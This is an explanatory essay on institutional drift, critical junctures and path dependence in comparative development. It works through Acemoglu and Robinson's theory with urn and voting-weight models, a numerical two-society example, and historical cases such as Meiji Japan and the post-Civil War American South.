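# Critical junctures, institutional drift and path dependence in comparative development, and whether transformative AI is such a juncture

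## What does the theory claim, and what do its terms mean?

Comparative development is the study of why some societies grew rich while others stayed poor. According to Daron Acemoglu's *Nobel Lecture* (2025), average income per head in the twelve richest countries is about 63 times the average in the eleven poorest. Scholars have attributed this gap to climate, culture, or rulers who did not know good policy from bad. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Acemoglu, an economist, and his co-author James Robinson reject all three explanations and trace the gap to institutions, the formal and informal rules that constrain how people in a society deal with one another.

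Acemoglu and Robinson explain why institutions differ with a sequence of events. Societies that start out alike drift apart slowly, because ordinary conflicts happen to end differently in each. For long periods the resulting differences are small and have little effect on how well people live. Then a large shock arrives, such as an epidemic, a new trade route or a new technology. It weakens the ruling group in one society and strengthens it in another, depending on the institutions already in place. Afterwards wealth and power reinforce each other and keep each society on its new course, so the two are further apart when the next shock arrives.

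One of the book's cases compares Japan and China in the nineteenth century. Both were under absolutist rule, but the Tokugawa family, which had governed Japan since 1600, had only a weak hold on the lords of the other large domains, while nobody in China had a comparable base from which to challenge the emperor. Britain then defeated China in the Opium Wars and imposed humiliating treaties, and in July 1853 four American warships entered Edo Bay and demanded trade concessions from Japan. The threat united the Tokugawa's opponents, who overthrew the regime in the Meiji Restoration of 1868 and rebuilt the country's institutions. Japan then grew rapidly, while China remained absolutist and stagnated.

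### Institutions, inclusive and extractive

The usual definition of institutions comes from the economic historian Douglass North, whose *Institutions* (1991) calls them "the humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic and social interaction". Formal constraints include constitutions, laws and property rights, and informal ones include taboos, customs and codes of conduct. Informal rules can protect merchants where no state does, as in an example North borrows from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who described the caravan trade in Morocco around 1900. A merchant paid a toll to a local strongman, who let it be known that anyone harming the merchant insulted him.

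Acemoglu defines institutions slightly differently. His definition covers economic arrangements such as contract law and public education, political arrangements that distribute power and limit its use, and the way officials interpret and enforce the law in practice. In his lecture, he treats norms and ideology as a separate force, though North would count many norms as institutions. The difference matters because anyone who says that two societies had nearly the same institutions before a shock has to decide whether customs count as institutions.

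Acemoglu and Robinson sort institutions by how widely they spread power and economic opportunity. Inclusive economic institutions give most people secure property, impartial courts, a free choice of occupation and the chance to start a business. Extractive ones take income from one part of society to benefit another. Barbados in 1680 illustrates why secure property alone does not make institutions inclusive. Of about 60,000 people, almost 39,000 were enslaved Africans, and most of these belonged to the 175 largest sugar planters. The planters could rely on the courts to uphold their contracts, since large planters filled 29 of the 40 posts of judge and justice of the peace. The enslaved majority had no rights even to their own labor.

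The book calls political institutions inclusive if power is constrained and shared among a broad range of groups, and if the state is strong enough to keep order across its territory. If either condition fails, the book calls them extractive. Somalia, where rival clans check one another and no government can enforce a law, is therefore in the same class as North Korea, where one party controls everything. This grouping stretches the ordinary meaning of "extractive" a good deal.

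Economic and political institutions support each other. An elite that controls politics can write economic rules in its own favor and spend the proceeds on soldiers and allies who keep it in control. Acemoglu and Robinson call this a vicious circle. In the virtuous circle, broadly shared political power protects broad access to economic opportunity, and people with their own property and income can resist anyone who tries to seize the state.

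### Two meanings of drift

Institutional drift is the slow, undirected divergence of similar societies through ordinary conflict. People in every society fight over income and power, and similar fights end differently because of a particular leader, an older custom or luck. Even hunter-gatherer bands settle on different rules for dividing a killed animal. On a larger scale, medieval Europe had hereditary occupations, as surnames like Baker and Cooper show, but the link between name and trade weakened until people named Cooper were no more likely than anyone else to make barrels. In India, a similar arrangement became the more rigid caste system. In the theory, this difference is a result of drift.

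The word "drift" comes from biology. In genetic drift, the make-up of a population changes because chance affects which individuals leave offspring, so two isolated populations can diverge even in identical surroundings. The book describes drift as random mutations adding up, which is a little loose, because mutation supplies new variants and drift changes how common they are. The analogy fits institutions in that nobody directs the divergence, and a variation that makes no difference in one environment may be decisive once the environment changes. It fits less well in that landlords and peasants have aims, which genes do not, and societies copy their neighbors on purpose.

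The last chapter of *Why Nations Fail*, *Understanding Prosperity and Poverty*, also describes drift as "not necessarily a cumulative process". Small differences can appear, disappear and appear again, as the authors think they did in Roman Britain. So the differences that matter are those present when the shock arrives, and a century earlier or later they might have been different or absent.

The authors accept that this limits the theory's predictive power. Few people in the fifteenth century would have picked Britain as the place where inclusive institutions would break through, and few in the middle of China's Cultural Revolution expected the growth that followed. The same chapter does forecast that growth in China would not last unless its political institutions opened up, and that Ethiopia and Rwanda were more likely to grow than Somalia or Afghanistan. But those forecasts rest on the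 claims about extractive institutions and strong states, so whether they come true tells us little about drift.

Political scientists such as Jacob Hacker and Kathleen Thelen use "drift" differently, to describe a rule that stays the same while the world around it changes, so its effect changes. The standard example is a minimum wage fixed in dollars, which buys less as prices rise unless legislators raise it. This is most clearly called policy drift. It can happen within a single society without a large shock, and it is often deliberate, since a group that gains from a rule's decay can block attempts to update it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's drift, the rules themselves change, and nobody intends the resulting divergence. The two kinds can overlap. If one country indexes its minimum wage to prices and its neighbor does not, policy drift in the second creates a small institutional difference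 between them.

### Critical junctures and path dependence

A critical juncture is a short period in which choices have an unusually large effect on which long-lasting path a society takes. In Acemoglu and Robinson's usage, it begins when a major event, or several at once, upsets the existing balance of economic or political power. The event may affect one country, as Mao Zedong's death in 1976 did, or dozens, as the end of European colonial rule did after the Second World War.

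A critical juncture can make institutions better or worse. In the book's account, the Black Death, the plague that reached Europe in the 1340s, helped free peasants in western Europe but led to harsher serfdom in the east. After independence, most governments in sub-Saharan Africa kept and intensified the colonial state's extractive methods; Botswana was one of the few exceptions. The authors also argue that luck during a juncture can affect the outcome. They doubt that England would have gained so much from Atlantic trade if bad weather and Spanish mistakes had not helped defeat the Armada in 1588.

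Other scholars define the term differently, and they still argue over it. The *Introduction to Symposium on Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* (2017) defines critical junctures as "major episodes of institutional innovation that generate an enduring legacy". On that definition, the juncture is the institutional change that follows the shock, and an upheaval that left no lasting legacy would not qualify.

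A process is path dependent if where it ends up depends on where it started or on what happened along the way. Acemoglu distinguishes this from persistence, in which institutions keep their original form. Under path dependence they change, perhaps a great deal, in a direction that depends on the starting point. His example is Costa Rica and Guatemala, which both belonged to the colonial Kingdom of Guatemala. Both changed a lot after independence, but Guatemala's institutions became much more repressive, partly because the two had started with farms and Indigenous populations of different sizes. *Institutional Change and Institutional Persistence* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2020) models institutional choice as a game between groups and argues that most institutions are constantly changing, in a direction shaped by past choices.

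### Where the ideas came from

The study of critical junctures began in political science. In 1967 Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan traced the party systems of Western Europe to much older conflicts over religion, nation-building and industry. Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier took up the approach in *Shaping the Political Arena* (1991). The book compares how Latin American states first brought organized labor into politics, and it follows the consequences over decades.

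The idea of path dependence came from the economics of technology. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, used the typewriter keyboard layout to show how remote events, some of them accidents, can influence an eventual outcome. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modeled competing technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. In this model, a few chance events can lock the economy into a technology that is not necessarily the most efficient. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, illustrates the mechanism with railway gauges. A gauge is worth more to a railway when more connecting lines use it, so a small early lead tends to grow.

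North applied the idea to institutions. Setting up a system of rules is expensive, and people then learn to work within it, sign contracts and make plans expecting it to last. Organizations that exist because of the rules have reason to defend them. North thought this explained why Latin American republics that adopted constitutions inspired by the US Constitution returned one after another to centralized bureaucratic rule.

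Acemoglu and Robinson added a delay between a small difference and its effects. In Arthur's model, a small event has an effect immediately, because each adoption makes the next one more attractive. In *Why Nations Fail*, a small difference can have no visible effect for centuries, or vanish, and it matters only if an outside shock occurs. This makes the theory harder to check. A historian of railway gauges can follow the leading gauge's growing share year by year, but a difference with no visible effect before the shock leaves much less evidence.

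In October 2024 Acemoglu and Robinson shared the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences with Simon Johnson, who had worked with them on the long-run effects of colonial rule. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences honored their research on "how institutions are formed and affect prosperity" (WBJB, 2024). Johnson (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, also reviews a broad body of research, and drift is a small part of it, so the prize does not show that this particular claim is correct. Acemoglu's own lecture does restate the claim that existing differences, even quite small ones, can have amplified effects in periods of disruption. He counts the spread of artificial intelligence as a possible case, alongside European colonialism and nineteenth-century industrialization.

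### Four claims that can be tested separately

The sequence bundles together four claims, and evidence for one of them does not establish the others.

First, the earlier difference must have been small in both size and effect. Institutions must have been similar, and their remaining differences must have had little influence on prosperity before the shock. Historians can check this against records of landholding, taxation, law and representative assemblies, if the records predate the divergence. Otherwise it is too easy to call a difference small because the later one was much bigger. Acemoglu and Robinson say that the gap between Japan and China was in many ways small relative to the gap separating both from Western Europe, which is a lenient standard. If the earlier difference was in fact large, the theory would lose most of its interest, because a large cause would simply have had a large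 effect.

The societies being compared must also have faced the same shock, because different shocks could by themselves make them diverge. The Japanese case looks weaker on this point than the book suggests. China fought and lost two wars against Western powers, while Japan faced a naval threat and could learn from China's defeat in the first of those wars.

Even if both conditions hold, the theory still needs evidence that the institutional difference decided the response, rather than geography, foreign support or luck in battle. Comparing one pair of countries can rarely show this, because any two countries differ in many ways. A larger set of cases helps if societies with the same prior feature tend to respond in the same way. The theory's emphasis on luck makes the test harder to pass, because Parliament's powers explain less of the outcome to the extent that the weather in 1588 determined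 it.

The last claim is that the gap between the societies remained or widened long after the shock had passed, and that something identifiable kept it open. The institutions themselves may have changed since the juncture, as institutions always do. A divergence that closed within a generation would count against the theory.

Korea, which the book uses to introduce inclusive and extractive institutions, meets only some of these conditions. In 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union divided one society at the 38th parallel, and by the late 1990s the South was about ten times as rich as the North. The gap has lasted, and neither climate nor older culture explains it well. But outside powers and the leaders they backed introduced the institutional difference when the country was divided; it did not come from earlier drift between North and South. Korea is therefore good evidence that institutions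 matter for prosperity, but almost no evidence that small homegrown differences decide how societies respond to a common shock.

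## How can a small difference between institutions become a large one?

*Why Nations Fail* argues mostly from cases. Unlike cases, mathematical models can check whether a small difference can have a large and lasting effect, and under what conditions. The simplest models rely on increasing returns, where each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, explains the idea with an urn.

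### Early accidents in an urn

Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, two of the three balls are then red, so the red share rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. A later draw changes the share less. If the urn has reached 100 balls, 50 of each color, drawing a red ball raises the red share from 0.5 to only about 0.505, or 51 out of 101.

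Early draws matter more because each added ball is a larger share of a small total and stays in the urn for more of the later draws. If the drawing goes on indefinitely, a red first draw raises red's chance of ending up in the majority from 50 percent to 75, while a red draw from 100 evenly split balls raises it only to 54. As the urn fills, the red share settles at a value that can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Pierson says a hundred repetitions would probably give a hundred different results.

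The urn is an incomplete picture of history because it ignores the order of events, which historians usually care a great deal about. Scott Page's 2006 essay *Path Dependence* points out that the order of past draws makes no difference once the number of balls of each color is known. Drawing red, red, blue leaves the same urn as drawing blue, red, red.

The urn also preserves early leads without enlarging them on average. If 60 percent of the balls are red, the next draw has a 60 percent chance of being red, so the expected share of red balls stays at 60 percent. Two societies can move to opposite extremes only if the feedback is stronger. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) reviews a more general version, which several groups of researchers developed independently in the early 1980s. In it, the chance of adding a red ball can be any function of the current share of red balls.

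A version of Arthur's model with two competing products has stronger feedback of this kind. Each new customer asks an odd number of earlier customers what they bought and copies the majority. If each asks three people, and 60 percent of earlier buyers chose product A, the chance that at least two of the three name A is about 65 percent, so A's lead tends to grow. Franchini and Balzan (2022) note in *Large Deviations Theory of Increasing Returns* that one product almost surely ends up with the whole market. Pierson thinks most path dependence in society is probably closer to a process with only two possible endpoints than to the simple urn.

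Starting differences can disappear even when feedback is strong. In one of Page's urn models, drawing either color makes that color more likely next time, but brown balls multiply so much faster than maroon ones that the urn always ends up almost entirely brown. The institutional equivalent would be a set of rules so productive, or so hard to displace, that every society eventually adopts it.

### Power

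Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), object that models built on many small random events leave out power, the most important thing in politics. One example they criticize is Arthur's story of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Chance events, such as a dog running into the road, give one side a lead, and eventually everyone drives on that side.

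In much of Europe, political authorities decided which side of the road people used. After some years of uncertainty, Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests then spread it to Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany, Poland and elsewhere. In the urn model, every draw adds one ball, whoever makes it, but a ruler's decision is like adding 900 blue balls to an urn that holds 50 of each color. That raises the blue share to 95 percent and overwhelms the effect of a hundred earlier events.

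This is a good objection to the urn, but it does not apply to every kind of increasing returns. Pierson describes a feedback in which people who hold political authority can rewrite institutions and policies in ways that add to their authority, so a small lead in political resources may become a very large one. We still cannot tell from this which leaders will use an opening or what they will do with it. Capoccia and Kelemen want historians to reconstruct those decisions.

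### Institutions as voting weights

Acemoglu and colleagues model a society as several groups, ordered by the policy they prefer, such as a tax rate. They build power into the framework by defining an institution as a set of weights that fixes how much each group counts in collective decisions. In a democracy everyone has equal weight, and in a dictatorship only one group has positive weight.

Each group cares about policy and about the institution itself. With the usual quadratic loss, a group whose ideal policy is b receives in each period a payoff of

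u = a(s) − (p − b)²

where p is the actual policy and s is the institution in force. The payoff falls as policy moves away from the group's ideal. The term a(s) covers what the institution does for the group in other ways, for example by encouraging investment. Groups also look ahead, but they value a payoff in the next period at only β times the same payoff today, where β is a number between 0 and 1.

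The group that decides is the effective median voter, the group in the middle of the weighted line. Neither the groups to its left nor the groups to its right add up to a majority. This group sets current policy at its own ideal. Its choice of institution is harder, because a change in the weights may let another group make the next decision.

A small difference in political weight may have no effect on policy until a shock makes it decisive. In one hypothetical society, the elite has 40 percent of the weight, merchants 30 and workers 30. In another, the figures are 45, 30 and 25. Merchants want policies between those the elite and workers want, and no group has a majority, so merchants decide and both societies have the same policy. Then an export boom shifts eight points of weight from workers to the elite in each society. The elite now has 48 percent in the first society, where merchants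 still decide, and 53 percent in the second, where it can rule alone.

A ruling group that is content with the current institution will keep it, so much of the chapter concerns reasons for giving it up. One reason is economic: a ruling group may accept less control over policy if another arrangement would serve its interests much better and it does not worry too much about what further changes might follow. The chapter's example is the Meiji Restoration, in which Japanese elites came to think they could not modernize the economy while elites and commoners were so unequal before the law.

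Rulers may also give way because they fear something worse. Suppose an elite would receive 10 under the present institution, 7 under democracy and nothing after a revolution. If the chance of revolution without reform is 28 percent, the elite can expect 7.2 by refusing, so it refuses. If the chance is 32 percent, it can expect only 6.8, so it concedes democracy. A difference of four percentage points in the chance of revolution therefore produces two different regimes. In practice, rulers can also use repression. The chapter contrasts Britain, where part of the elite chose to extend the vote gradually, with the repressive measures that followed the revolutions of 1848 in France, Germany, Hungary, Italy and Sweden. These countries differed in many other ways too, so the contrast does not show that a small difference was responsible.

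Rivals' expectations about one another can make the effect of a small difference larger. *Political Economy in a Changing World* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2015) illustrates this with a simplified Russia before 1917, with a tsar, moderates and Bolsheviks. If the Bolsheviks had no chance of taking power, moderates in government would not want to repress anyone. Once a takeover is possible, the moderates may repress the Bolsheviks, and they have more reason to do so if they expect the Bolsheviks to repress them in turn. The paper suggests that small differences in economic interests, or in how much repression hurt a government politically, could help explain why Russia saw so much more repression than Britain, which others have attributed to political culture. The model shows that these small differences could have been enough to cause the gap, but it does not establish that they did.

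### Why lasting differences need more than one steady state

A steady state is an arrangement that reproduces itself until something disturbs it. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that institutions can persist in a meaningful sense only if there are multiple steady states. With only one, every society would eventually reach the same institutions, and its starting point would affect only the route. Page describes an urn that behaves this way. Each draw adds a ball of the color opposite to the one drawn, so the share of red balls returns to one half regardless of the first draws. Politics might work similarly if each success of one party provoked its opponents to organize.

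Even when there are several steady states, a given society may be able to reach only one of them, depending on where it starts. For example, very autocratic societies might always move toward oligarchy, and more participatory ones always toward democracy.

Random events make it harder for differences to last. Page emphasizes a theorem about processes with a finite number of states and fixed odds of moving between them. If the process can get from any state to any other, however unlikely that is, the long-run odds of being in each state do not depend on where it started.

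Suppose that a dictatorship has a 1 percent chance each year of becoming a democracy and that a democracy has a 0.5 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship. In the long run, every country has a two-thirds chance of being a democracy, however it started. After a century, though, a country that started as a democracy is still 22 percentage points more likely to be one than a country that started as a dictatorship. After three centuries, the gap is about one point. A difference that has lasted a hundred years may therefore still be fading. This matters little for explaining why one country is richer than another today, but it is a serious problem for the claim that a juncture settled things permanently.

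### Intrinsic and extrinsic change

In Result 6 of their chapter, Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of path-dependent change, intrinsic and extrinsic. Suppose two societies start with different institutions, and let A(t) and B(t) be their institutions in period t.

In intrinsic path-dependent change, two societies' internal politics are enough to keep their institutions different, without any shock. Each society follows a fixed sequence of institutions. The two sequences differ in every period, and the gap A(t) − B(t) does not tend to zero over time.

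In extrinsic path-dependent change, the two societies' institutions also differ in every period, but the gap would tend to zero without a shock. In each period t, a shock changes the environment with probability q(t) > 0. If this happens in period T, each society continues under the new conditions from its current institution, A(T) or B(T). The change is extrinsic if the gap between these new sequences does not tend to zero.

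The published statement of Result 6 appears to have a misprint. It requires the gap to remain open without a shock in the extrinsic case as well, but the explanation directly after it makes clear that the two societies are meant to converge in that case without the shock.

A historian could in principle tell intrinsic from extrinsic change by looking at the societies before the shock. If the change was intrinsic, they should already have been on separate courses, and the shock may only have sped things up. If it was extrinsic, they should have been growing more alike. The second pattern is a demanding test for historical evidence to meet, and the chapter accepts the weaker condition of staying similar in an actual case. It classes the divergence of Costa Rica and Guatemala as extrinsic on the presumption that, without new opportunities to export coffee, the two would have stayed similar and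 perhaps converged.

Institutional drift fits these models only loosely. In *Why Nations Fail*, small differences come and go, so they need not be shrinking when the shock arrives. In the 2015 article by Acemoglu and colleagues, institutions move in only one direction between shocks, for example toward more democracy, and can reverse only when a shock occurs. They therefore can't drift back and forth unless we count every minor political fight as a small shock. The result also depends on ordering all groups and institutions along a single scale, which is difficult where people divide over both class and religion. Neither model explains where the original difference came from.

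### Two societies and one shock

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Give each society a score s between 0, for fully extractive institutions, and 1, for fully inclusive ones. One society starts at 0.45 and the other at 0.55. Before the shock, the score in the next period, written s′, follows the rule

s′ = s + 0.2(0.5 − s)

so each society closes a fifth of its distance from 0.5 in every period. After three periods they stand at 0.474 and 0.526. Left alone, they would become almost identical.

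Then a shock hits both societies and changes the rule to

s′ = s + 2s(1 − s)(s − 0.5)

The last factor is positive above 0.5 and negative below it, so 0.5 is now a tipping point, and societies on either side move away from it. The factors s and (1 − s) stop the movement at 0 and 1, which are the new steady states. This is another form of the rule for the customers who each ask three people. If a share s of the population favors inclusive institutions, s′ is the chance that at least two of three people picked at random do. The table shows what happens if the shock comes after three periods.

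| Periods after the shock | Lower society | Higher society | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.474 | 0.526 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.443 | 0.557 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.373 | 0.627 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.233 | 0.767 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.051 | 0.949 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

The gap between the two societies halves before the shock and reaches its maximum within ten periods after it. The change is extrinsic because the gap would have closed without the shock. If the second rule had applied from the beginning, the societies would have separated without a shock, and the change would have been intrinsic.

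So Acemoglu and Robinson's claim is coherent. Two societies can be growing more alike, suffer the same shock, and still end up at opposite extremes because of a small difference that was disappearing. A shock that left the first rule in place and only moved both societies down by 0.1 would have had no lasting effect. The example doesn't show that such a divergence has ever happened, since anyone can write down rules that produce one.

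By a convenient coincidence, the score toward which the societies in the example converge before the shock is also the tipping point from which they diverge afterward. If the tipping point had been 0.4, both societies would have been above it and both would have ended at 1. The size of the difference between two societies matters much less than whether the tipping point lies between them. Under the second rule, societies at 0.55 and 0.95 end up at the same score, while societies at 0.49 and 0.51 end up at opposite ends of the scale.

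If the tipping point is slightly off center, at 0.48 for example, the date of the shock can decide the outcome. The lower society, climbing slowly from 0.45, passes 0.48 between the fourth and fifth periods, so a shock in period four sends it to 0, while the same shock in period five sends it to 1. The 2015 article by Acemoglu and colleagues contains a more general result of this kind. In some environments, a democracy that reaches a "sufficiently democratic constitution" before a severe shock will survive permanently, while one still moving toward such a constitution will collapse. Two countries on the same path could therefore end up differently only because one started a few years earlier.

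### When accident or choice decides

The example of the two societies has no randomness, so the starting point fully determines the outcome. Page calls this sensitivity to initial conditions and distinguishes it from early path dependence, where random early events shift the odds of what comes later, as in the urn. Real societies presumably have some of both, and the balance depends on how much of the inherited difference is left when the shock arrives.

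Suppose the shock comes after 20 periods instead of three. The societies then stand at 0.4994 and 0.5006, a gap of about 0.001. If nothing else happens, they still go to 0 and 1, though this takes about nineteen periods rather than ten. But a disturbance of only 0.01, such as a failed coup or an unusually capable reformer, would lift the lower society to 0.5094, and it would end at 1 along with its neighbor. If the shock had come after three periods, the same disturbance would have raised the lower society from 0.474 to 0.484, and it would still have fallen to 0.

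Suppose each society receives one random disturbance at the moment of the shock, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the shock comes after three periods, the lower society stays below the tipping point more than 99 percent of the time. If it comes after 20, the figure is 52 percent. About half of the pairs shocked after 20 periods would still end up at opposite extremes, but in 45 percent of those diverging pairs, the society with slightly worse institutions would become the inclusive one. A historian studying one diverging pair could easily mistake some older difference between the two countries for the cause.

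Deliberate choices can have the same effect as accidents, and the example gives a rough measure of how much they matter at different times. In the version where the shock comes after three periods, a push of 0.026 at the moment of the shock would send the lower society to 1 instead of 0. A push at the very beginning would have to be 0.05, because the pull toward 0.5 removes about half of any early push before the shock arrives. After the shock, the push reformers would need grows to 0.127 after four periods and 0.267 after six, about ten times what would have been enough when the shock hit.

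## What keeps a society on its path, and how do societies leave it?

In the example of the two societies, a formula moved each one toward an end of the scale. In a real society people have to do this, and they need a motive and the means. The motive, according to Result 1 of the chapter by Acemoglu and colleagues, is that people in power tend to like the rules that put them there.

The result follows from the payoff in the voting-weights model, u = a(s) − (p − b)². A ruling group with ideal policy b loses (b′ − b)² if it lets a group with ideal policy b′ set policy, so it will give up control only if the new institution raises a(s) by more than that. Doubling the distance between the two groups' ideals therefore quadruples the required gain. A ruling group at 0.2 needs a gain of more than 0.09 to hand control to a group at 0.5, and more than 0.36 to hand it to a group at 0.8.

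Broad coalitions also favor the rules that empower them, so Result 1 applies to inclusive institutions as much as to extractive ones. The people in power defend their position differently under the two kinds of institutions.

### How power reproduces itself

The vicious circle starts when a small group uses the state to take income from everyone else. In colonial Sierra Leone, farmers had to sell their export crops to official marketing boards, which could pay them far less than the crops were worth. Such income pays for the regime's defense, but it also makes the state worth fighting over, since a country run this way offers few other routes to wealth. When the regime falls, the winner takes over institutions that still work. Siaka Stevens, who led Sierra Leone from 1968 to 1985, had opposed colonial rule, but he kept the marketing boards, relied on the same chiefs as the British and ran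 a similar monopoly over diamonds.

In Ethiopia, a committee of Marxist officers called the Derg overthrew Emperor Haile Selassie in 1974 and nationalized the land. One of its ministers later recalled that the revolutionaries at first thought neckties criminal. By 1978 senior officials were wearing designer suits, and the Derg's leader, Mengistu Haile Mariam, was governing from the emperor's palace. In *Why Nations Fail*, Acemoglu and Robinson call this pattern the iron law of oligarchy. The phrase comes from the sociologist Robert Michels, who argued that hierarchies reproduce themselves even when entirely new people take over.

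The book tries to explain two exceptions to the law, the English revolution of 1688 and the French one of 1789. Both had the support of merchants who wanted open markets, both relied on broad coalitions, and both countries had some tradition of power sharing. These suggestions are sensible, but the book bases them on two cases already known to have succeeded.

In other countries, the same families stayed in charge. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas*, reproduce genealogies showing that 48 Central American presidents descended from a single conquistador, Cristóbal de Alfaro. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because one man can have a great many descendants after four centuries, and ancestry doesn't show how a president governed. Of the 48, 25 governed Costa Rica, whose institutions became much less repressive than Guatemala's.

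### The American South after slavery

An elite can lose its legal privileges but keep most of its influence. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore distinguish de jure power from de facto power. Political institutions allocate de jure power, for example through the right to vote. A group has de facto power because of its wealth, weapons or ability to organize.

*Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2008) models how an elite can use de facto power to make up for losing de jure power. Suppose, using invented numbers, that control over labor law is worth 100 to a group of landowners, and that 30 units of influence, bought at a price of 1 each, give them a 70 percent chance of getting it. Their expected gain is 70 − 30 = 40. Then their workers win the vote, which cancels out 10 units. The landowners can buy 40 units to restore their 70 percent chance, and still expect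 to gain 30. Democracy has lowered their expected gain but not their chance of controlling the law. If the vote had canceled out 50 units, the same chance would have cost 80, more than the 70 it was worth, and they would have stopped paying for it. In what Acemoglu and Robinson call a captured democracy, elections continue while economic institutions still favor the elite.

Their main historical example is the South after the Civil War. The planters lost their slaves in the defeat, and the freedmen gained the vote, but the planters kept their land. Congressman George Washington Julian had asked what use abolition would be "if the old agricultural basis of aristocratic power shall remain". President Andrew Johnson blocked a plan to give freedmen forty acres each.

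The planters then rebuilt their control over labor. Alabama's Black Code of 1865 punished vagrancy and made it illegal to entice workers away from an employer, and planters used Ku Klux Klan terror to keep Black laborers in the cotton fields. After federal troops withdrew in 1877, Southern states gradually took the vote from most Black citizens, and from many poor whites, through poll taxes and literacy tests. Southern income per head fell from about 70 percent of the US average before the war to about half, and stayed there until the 1940s. In 1900 all but two of the states outside the South had a compulsory schooling law, but Kentucky was the only Southern state with one.

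The historian Jonathan Wiener found that 18 of the 25 largest landholders in part of western Alabama in 1870 came from families that had belonged to the elite in 1860. The society they led was much poorer, though. John Walton of Marengo County was still among the 25, but the value of his real estate had fallen from $250,000 in 1860 to $50,000 in 1870.

*The Long Shadow of Slavery* (Bellani, Hager and Maurer, 2022) examines the political rather than economic survival of slave-owning families. It matches about three quarters of the Texas legislators who served between 1860 and 1900 to their own, their fathers' or their grandfathers' entries in the 1860 census. Some 54 percent came from slave-owning families, compared with about 29 percent of all Texas families, and in 1900 the share was still around half. Families with at least 20 slaves made up fewer than 3 percent of the state's families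 in 1860 but supplied 11.5 percent of legislators in 1900, almost the same share as in 1861. So in Texas the old elite soon recovered de jure power as well.

Rich families do well in politics almost everywhere, so these shares alone do not demonstrate capture. Bellani and colleagues also cite Dupont and Rosenbloom, who found that wealthy Southerners kept their position less often than wealthy Northerners. The legislators' votes are better evidence. Legislators from slave-owning families were more likely than others in their party to oppose schooling and voting rights for Black Texans, and to support a poll tax.

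In *The Persistence of de Facto Power*, Ager compared counties across the American South and found that those with a richer planter elite before the Civil War did significantly worse economically in the decades after it. This fits the theory, but the richest planters tended to live where cotton grew best, and dependence on cotton could have held a county back regardless of who governed it.

Formal power still mattered while someone enforced it. In 1869, Texas elected a legislature under congressional supervision, with federal authorities protecting Black voters. The share of members from slave-owning families dropped sharply. That legislature created a state board of education, but later legislatures practically abolished the state school system. Trevon Logan found that places with Black officeholders in this period had higher tax revenue, more land redistribution and higher Black literacy.

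The Southern system broke down in the mid-twentieth century. The Depression made Southern politicians less willing to block federal programs. Black workers left in large numbers from the 1940s on, and by the end of the 1950s machines were picking half the crop in the main cotton states, so planters had less control over cheap labor and less need for it. Historians disagree about whether the machines drove workers away or a shortage of workers led planters to mechanize. The civil rights movement and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 then restored Black Southerners' formal power, and the old elite could not take it away again.

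### Why some elites obey their own laws

The virtuous circle also depends on the ruling group having a motive to obey the law, because a group that could ignore the law often has reason to. *Why Nations Fail* looks for that motive in eighteenth-century England. In 1723 a Whig-controlled Parliament passed the Black Act, which made some fifty offenses punishable by hanging. It was aimed at men with blackened faces who raided landowners' deer parks. Some of those landowners had shut villagers out of land where they used to graze animals and gather firewood. The next year the government prosecuted John Huntridge for helping deer thieves near Richmond Park. Robert Walpole, the most powerful minister in the country, had an interest in the park and collected evidence himself. A jury of landowners and gentry acquitted Huntridge, partly because of irregularities in that evidence.

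Acemoglu and Robinson think the Whigs accepted such verdicts because they governed as part of a coalition. A government that could override a jury to hang a deer thief could also override one to seize a merchant's property, and no member of the coalition could be sure of controlling the next government. The Huntridge case is weak evidence for this because it is a single acquittal. It shows that the law could defeat a minister, but not that it usually did. Courts hanged or transported many other defendants, and the Act remained in force for a century.

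The book's economic argument is easier to generalize. Widely spread income helps people resist a seizure of power and reduces the gain from attempting one. Early nineteenth-century Britain had no serfs and few protected monopolies, so its landowners had less to lose from sharing power than Russia's did. A free press helps people learn of a threat while they can still act, and the English state gave up censorship soon after 1688.

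In the United States, a new concentration of wealth threatened the virtuous circle. By 1890 Standard Oil controlled 88 percent of the country's refined oil. But farmers angry at the railroads and other big companies had already won control of eleven midwestern legislatures in 1873 and 1874, and in 1890 Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act, which reform-minded presidents later used against the trusts. In the same years, Southern planters were completing their return to power. Both regions were under the same federal constitution, so the formal rules alone cannot explain the difference. The Midwest had many independent farmers, while the cotton counties had a few large landowners and many landless laborers.

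### Three ways out

Rulers sometimes refuse a reform they would like in itself, because it would let someone else make the next decision. Acemoglu and colleagues state this as Result 4. Suppose a king receives 10 a year under absolute rule, 12 under a constitution that brings merchants into government, and 4 under full democracy. If the merchants would introduce democracy a year later, accepting the constitution gives him 12 for one year and 4 every year after that. He will refuse if he values income next year at more than a quarter of the same income this year, so a ruler who cares more about the future is more likely to refuse.

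This helps to explain why the Meiji Restoration did not come from the Tokugawa regime. The lords of Satsuma, Chōshū, Tosa and Aki overthrew it, and *Why Nations Fail* calls the result a revolution. It was still a reform from above, since its leaders belonged to the elite, but the existing rules had kept them out of national government, so they had little reason to defend those rules. They also had their own land and soldiers. Like the Southern planters, they had more de facto power than their legal position gave them, but they used it to replace the system rather than preserve it. In 1871 the new government abolished the domains, including those of the lords who had put it in office.

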